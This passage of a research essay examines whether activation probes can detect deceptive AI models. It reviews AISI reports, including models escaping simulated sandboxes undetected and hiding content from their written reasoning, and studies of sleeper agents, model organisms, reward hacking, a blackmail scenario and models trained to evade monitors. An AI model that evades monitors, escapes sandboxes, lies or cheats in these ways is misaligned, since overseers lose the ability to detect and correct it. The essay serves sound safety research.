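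Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that a deceptive model might lie if asked whether it had recognised a test, but their verbalizer may still report honestly because it is a separate model, rewarded for describing activations fully. However, a verbalizer that explains 60% to 80% of the variance still misses some of it, and a deceptive plan might account for so little variance that omitting it would hardly reduce the reward.

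But a model may not need to target a particular monitor. Different probes for deception on the same model often rely on related information, because they all depend on how the model represents deception. If the model learned a general way to represent deception more like honesty, it could weaken probes it had never encountered, including ones built later. The earlier calculation about random changes would not apply, because this change would target a concept the model already represents.

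A model could develop this skill without anyone intending to teach it, as two Olmo models developed control over their activations during ordinary training. In the programming experiments, the judge used in training lost accuracy, and so did judges kept out of training. This is another reason for caution, although those judges read text rather than activations.

The first argument has more support so far, because the general skill would have to include suppression, which most models do badly. But the models in those tests had no known training in suppression. A better test would train a model to lower the score of a monitor for one property, such as toxicity, and then try monitors for other properties, such as deception, that were not used in the training. If those monitors worked as well as they do on a model without this training, there would be much less reason to worry about a general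 skill.

### AISI's two reports in 2026

In their May study, Taylor and colleagues call methods that examine a model's internals "a promising backstop", but don't consider them mature enough to compensate if other kinds of oversight fail. They identify more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They rate written reasoning as the most informative signal at present, and treat monitoring of actions alone as a minimum that works best when the harm is obvious.

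In his own notes on the study, Taylor adds that problems are usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of them. He gives isolated backdoors and AISI's most difficult sandbagging models as examples. If he is right, the hardest cases for present methods are different from strategic hiding, which requires the model to represent what it is hiding.

The December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported measurements from AISI's tests of new models before their release. Many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures.

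Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping certain content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models leave content out without being told to.

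AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off and excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there (0.36 × 45%) ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

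None of these figures measures concealment in activations. The sandbox test shows what a model can do when asked, but the many refusals show that having an ability doesn't imply having a motive to use it. The mathematics result may make activation monitors more important, because a model that solves a problem without writing down the steps leaves less for a text monitor to read but still computes the answer in its activations.

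It is less certain that present tools can read that work. Henry cites a December 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team says most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complex environments. OpenAI is nevertheless looking into activation monitoring, among other methods, as its models' written reasoning becomes less reliable.

### Probes that miss when nothing is hiding

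A probe can also miss harmful behaviour because it never detected the right thing. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) tested whether activations reveal a harmful act before the model carries it out. It tried three methods on three models, and none gave a reliable early warning.

The first was a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original, with an AUROC of 1.000. But it never reached its alarm threshold in 143 conversations checked just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply that the researchers had started. The direction identified which model was running but was little help in predicting what the model would do next.

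The second method used probes on Llama-3.1-8B, again at the end of an unsafe beginning. The probes identified the prompt's subject almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting whether the model would continue reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. In five out of six cases, a probe trained on one subject gave no improvement on another.

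For the third, they used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could choose blackmail. The directions seemed meaningful, but two versions of the scenario with the same opening produced indistinguishable activations until the text first differed. This is expected, because a model computes each activation from the text up to that point. If the decision depends on a later email, no probe can find the decision in the activations from before that email. The effects of adding the emotion directions to the activations also looked less specific once the researchers compared them with the effects of adding unrelated directions, such as those for cats and weather.

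All of these failures can be explained without concealment. If a probe like the one for Llama gave a low score just before a harmful action, the most likely explanation would be that the probe had learned to recognise the subject of the conversation. Apparent successes also need caution, because a description of Claude's activations that names a benchmark might reflect the question's familiar format. The researchers found it difficult to design a judge that could distinguish this from a belief that Claude was being tested.

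Probes may work better during an act than before it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating, and probes that detect the cheating as it happens. This is compatible with the result of Fomin and colleagues, because a model may represent that it is cheating once it has started, even if nothing in its earlier activations predicted that it would. Goodfire has a commercial interest in such probes, so independent tests would be useful.

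Before treating a missed detection as evidence of hiding, an investigator should check whether the same probe detects the same behaviour, at the same point in the conversation, in a model with no reason to hide it. If the probe misses it there too, the investigator can't infer anything about the suspected model's intentions from its low score.

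## Which party each experiment models

In some of these experiments somebody wanted the monitor to fail, and in others nobody did. Anthropic's bounty participants were trying to get past Claude's classifiers. Cundy and Gleave's models learned to tell undetected lies only because those lies earned more than the truth. The table compares nine experiments on who wanted evasion and on four other points. (For an outside attacker, honesty means sending a harmless request.)

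| Experiment | Who wanted evasion? | What could change? | Monitor's score or gradients available? | Could honesty score as well? | Monitor retrained afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests to Gemini | Researchers | Prompt text | Neither | No, a harmless request gets no forbidden help | No |
| Probes on sleeper agents | Nobody | Weights | Neither | No, training required the planted behaviour | Built only after training |
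| Routine model updates | Nobody | Weights | Neither | Yes, nothing rewarded a low score | Yes, and accuracy mostly recovered |
| Lie detector used for labelling | Nobody | Weights, but only the text affected the score | Score, through the rater's choices | No, a missed lie earned more than the truth | Yes, in the follow-up, with little change |
| Probe reward for correcting false claims | Nobody | Weights, but only the text affected the score | Score, as a reward | Yes, the model could admit a mistake | No, but tested on the trained model |
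| Probe penalty on toxic text | Nobody | Weights | Gradients | Hardly, because the two aims conflicted | Yes, and new probes still worked |
| Probe penalty for cheating at programming | Nobody | Weights | Score, as a penalty | Only on problems the model could solve | Same probe compared before and after |
| Neurofeedback with a fixed sentence | Researchers, by instruction | How the model processed the sentence | Score after every turn | No, the reply was fixed | No, the weights never changed |
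| Audit of Claude Opus 4.6 | Nobody, as far as the audit shows | The model's own text and computation | None known | Unknown | Reading tool built for this model |

Four experiments used a probe's score in training. Models learned to evade the probe on the lie-detector and programming tasks, where behaving honestly often couldn't earn as much reward, but they showed no sign of evasion when correcting false claims. The toxic-text experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because newly trained probes still worked there. The experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so comparing them can't show how much the reward available for honesty affected evasion.

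Results can differ widely even for one party with one kind of access. Kramár and colleagues kept publicly known jailbreaks and disguised requests out of the data they used to train Gemini's probes and set the thresholds. Their windowed probe missed 2.4% of the requests with known jailbreaks and 42% of the disguised ones. Both tests model an outsider who can only send text. Neither test measures how well the probe would do if Google trained it on such prompts.

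### Deliberate evasion

In three published demonstrations, the aim of defeating activation monitors came from the researchers. In 2024, one team played an outside attacker with access to gradients. In 2025, McGuinness and colleagues fine-tuned a model to hide harmless concepts, and Baldelli and colleagues report that it learned to evade monitors it had not encountered. Another team rewarded a model for evading monitors in 2025, which assumes control of the model's training.

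One worry is that a model could learn a general skill of hiding its activations and so defeat a monitor that its developer had kept secret. The result from McGuinness and colleagues suggests that deliberate training can produce such a skill, at least to some degree. It does not establish whether a model would acquire the skill without being trained to hide.

The next table shows how well each experiment represents the four parties. The ratings are based on who acts and with what access, not on whether the task was realistic.

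| Experiment | Outside attacker | Customer with fine-tuning access | Developer's own training | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests to Gemini | Partly | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Bounty attacks on Claude | Well | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Probes on sleeper agents | Not at all | Partly | Not at all | Partly |
| Routine model updates | Not at all | Well, if honest | Partly | Not at all |
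| Lie detector used for labelling | Not at all | Not at all | Well | Not at all |
| The three experiments with probe rewards or penalties | Not at all | Not at all | Well | Not at all |
| Neurofeedback with a fixed sentence | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Partly |
| Audit of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Partly |
| Outside attack with gradients, 2024 | Well, if the attacker has the weights | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
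| Model fine-tuned to evade, 2025 | Not at all | Well, if the customer controls the objective | Not at all | Partly |
| Model rewarded for evading, 2025 | Not at all | Well, if the customer controls the objective | Partly | Partly |

The disguised requests only partly represent a real user, because the attacker had one attempt at each request and a real user can try again. The sleeper agent experiment represents only a customer of a hosted service. Rewarding a model for evasion only partly represents a developer, who would normally reward good work and get evasion as a side effect.

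### Model organisms as stand-ins

None of the experiments represents a misaligned model well. Researchers don't know whether any present model has a lasting hidden aim, and a model that had one might hide it from their tests. They can instead train a model to have a flaw so that they can study it, and such a model is called a model organism. The term comes from biology, where researchers may give mice a disease to test treatments for people.

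Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made the case for this approach in a 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They argue that very deceptive models would escape detection, so research has to begin with models known to be deceptive because someone made them so. A developer can then test a monitor on a case where the right answer is known.

One model trained to evade monitors is also enough to refute the claim that deception always leaves a trace a probe can read, however that model came about. Such a model gives a monitor a harder test than a model without that training. A developer who tests only on models that don't try to hide could badly overestimate the monitor.

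The main objection is that the experimenter supplied both the aim and the training, so success says little about whether a model would come to hide by itself. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that future models will learn to hide without anyone intending it. If they will, deliberate training would surely succeed too. If they won't, it might still succeed 80% of the time. After a success, the probability is

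0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 6%

Deliberately training a model to evade monitors is much more likely to produce evasion than accident is. If deliberate training failed, that would be strong evidence that evasion is unlikely to arise by accident, whereas success would raise concern only slightly. This holds even though the actual probabilities are unknown. Hubinger and colleagues reason similarly about models that behave well in training and badly afterwards. If ordinary safety training removed this behaviour from every model built to have it, they would take that as evidence that it is unlikely to arise in practice.

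Their post describes four degrees of realism:

1. The model can behave badly when someone trains or prompts it to.
2. It does so in conditions chosen to make the behaviour likely.
3. It does so under normal training.
4. It does so even though its developer designed the training to prevent it.

The two models trained to evade in 2025 belong at the first level. The lie-detector and programming experiments belong at the second, because nobody told those models to evade but the researchers had made lying or cheating easy to reward. Claude's silence about recognising tests belongs at the third, because it arose in a model that Anthropic had trained for release, but it wasn't evidence of hidden activations. Hubinger and colleagues propose giving a model a lot of help to evade at first, then removing that help step by step. A result is better evidence of how likely evasion is when the model needed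 less help to start evading.

### One organism for two parties

Anthropic built its sleeper agents to model two parties, as Hubinger, who worked on them, explained in a podcast interview (AXRP episode 39, 2024). The first is someone who tampers with the training data or fine-tunes the model without the developer's knowledge. The second is a model that pretends to share its developer's aims so that it can pursue different ones later.

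Some of the sleeper agents learned only the backdoor, so they are closer to a case of tampering. Others also learned from written examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process, so they are closer to a model that pretends. Hubinger said the work studied the consequences of having such a model, not how likely one is to arise.

There is some evidence that the reasoning affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers edited the reasoning, the behaviour followed the edited version. Learning the reasoning also made the backdoor harder to remove with safety training in the largest models, though easier in the smallest. The results from the largest models gave no support to some people's earlier hope that training would cut out the pretending and leave a model that behaved well for its own sake.

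Daniel Filan, the interviewer, compared such a model to an actor improvising the part of a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but the actor still has different motives from a chef. Hubinger thinks this is probably close to the truth. In his view, the model is still following instructions at a deeper level, and has absorbed the instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. He still considers the comparison with a real deceiver useful, because the bad behaviour depends on reasoning about how to fool the training process.

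Another result from the same work shows how easily a model can play a role. The researchers offered to let their models pursue their true goals if they revealed them. The model they had started from, which had no training in deception, was the most willing to accept, and it made up a goal to confess.

Hubinger considers the sleeper agents adequate for many tests of behaviour but less so for tests of a model's internals, because the results of those tests depend on exactly how the flaw got into the model. Anthropic's simple probe detected the sleeper agents very well, but he said this doesn't imply that it would work in practice. When Filan suggested that safety training might work better on real deception, Hubinger replied that it could work better or worse.

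### How the method of construction affects detection

Two later studies measured how much it matters how a model is built. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each. Each model had one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates.

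They then tried to identify each quirk from activations on unrelated prompts. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With it, an AI investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers also trained "student" models to imitate the outputs of models that already had a quirk. The investigator identified the students' quirks 16.3% of the time on average, and 5.6% of the time when the model they imitated had learned its quirk through DPO.

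Nobody had trained any of these models to hide, but an auditor who examined only the students might suspect concealment. An auditor who examined only the original models might trust the tool too much. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original models were easier to read partly because their training text had an unnatural style that students don't pick up. The tests resemble an audit before release, since the quirk did not appear in the prompts. A probe that reads activations while a model shows its quirk might do better.

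Training can also damage a model in ways that affect detection. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. Retraining with DPO repaired much of the damage. In the models whose general abilities recovered most, the rule also tended to become easier to recover with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely words.

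Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 models from the *Lottery* study. Models that had kept more of their general knowledge tended to have quirks that were easier to read with the logit lens (rank correlation 0.76).

The two studies define realism differently and get their main results with different tools, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Wang and colleagues compare a finished organism with the model it came from, and found that organisms more like the original were easier to read. Szablewski and colleagues try to imitate the way a quirk might enter a model during its normal training, and more realistic training often made the quirks harder to find. Until someone separates these effects, a developer can't correct for an organism's artificiality by assuming that real misalignment would be easier, or harder, to detect.

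For a model trained to evade, damage adds another uncertainty. Its deceptive answers may score low because it learned to hide, or because training disrupted its representations more generally. Wang and colleagues offer a way to reduce such damage, which is to blend the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

If a weight is 2 in the original model and 6 in the trained one, q = 0.75 gives 5. Wang and colleagues developed the method for models with planted quirks and biases, but researchers could try it on a model trained to evade. They would lower q until the model's general abilities returned, then check whether it still deceived and still evaded the monitor. If it did both, damage from training would be a less likely explanation for the evasion.

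A model trained to evade monitors is a good stand-in for a customer who controls the training objective, because that customer could do exactly what the experimenter did. It can also stand in for a misaligned model, but then it can only expose a weak monitor, not show how often misalignment arises. Testing a monitor also takes more than one such model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend trying each tool on models built in several different ways, which also makes sense for models trained to evade.

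### From a gradient attack to a scheming model

When researchers use gradients to make a probe miss a harmful answer, they supply the aim, calculate which changes would lower the probe's score, and make those changes from outside the model. Their success does not by itself show that a scheming model, meaning a misaligned model that deliberately deceives its developers, could do the same.

In the earlier two-number example, an attacker might find a prompt that moves a deceptive answer from (3, 1), where the probe catches it, to (1, 1), where the probe misses it. A scheming model has to work with whatever prompt the user sends, so it would have to make the same change through its own processing, probably without knowing that the probe reads only the first number. The models in the fixed-sentence experiments generally couldn't lower a safety monitor's score, even when they saw the score after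 every turn.

The attack shows that this model has a state in which it produces a harmful answer and the probe gives a low score, so a developer can no longer argue that the probe is safe because no such state exists. Testing whether the model can reach that state by itself requires another experiment, in which nobody chooses the prompt to fool the probe or edits the activations.

Confusing the two parties can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. Keeping the weights secret makes a gradient attack much harder for an outsider, but it doesn't protect against a scheming model, which already runs on those weights.

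### From weak control to safe training

The reverse mistake would be to conclude that, because models can barely control their activations during a conversation, a developer can safely reward them for low probe scores. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that neurofeedback can give an upper bound on the threat from a model's control of its activations, because it makes that control artificially easy. That bound would apply only to models with fixed weights, and only if they tried as hard as they could. Training changes the weights, and McGuinness and colleagues' model learned to evade monitors through training.

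Training can also produce evasion in a model that has no control over its activations, as long as its answers vary. For example, a model might write eight deceptive answers to the same question, with probe scores that happen to range from 2.6 to 3.4. If lower scores earn more reward, training makes the low-scoring answers more likely, and the next eight might range from 2.4 to 3.2. If every round lowered the scores by 0.2, all eight answers would score below the probe's threshold of 2 after eight rounds. Real training is less regular, and it might favor honest answers instead if they earned as much reward.

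Something similar happened in the lie-detector experiment, where models evaded the detector just by writing different lies. Researchers could not have predicted that from a neurofeedback test with a fixed sentence. To find out whether a reward is safe, a developer has to train a model with it and then check the model's honesty independently.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that has learned through training to tell lies a probe misses may still be unable to lower the probe's score on request. Its evasion is a learned habit, and a new probe that recognises those lies might catch all of them. A model that could deliberately change its activations might also evade the new probe, but only if it could find out what that probe detects.
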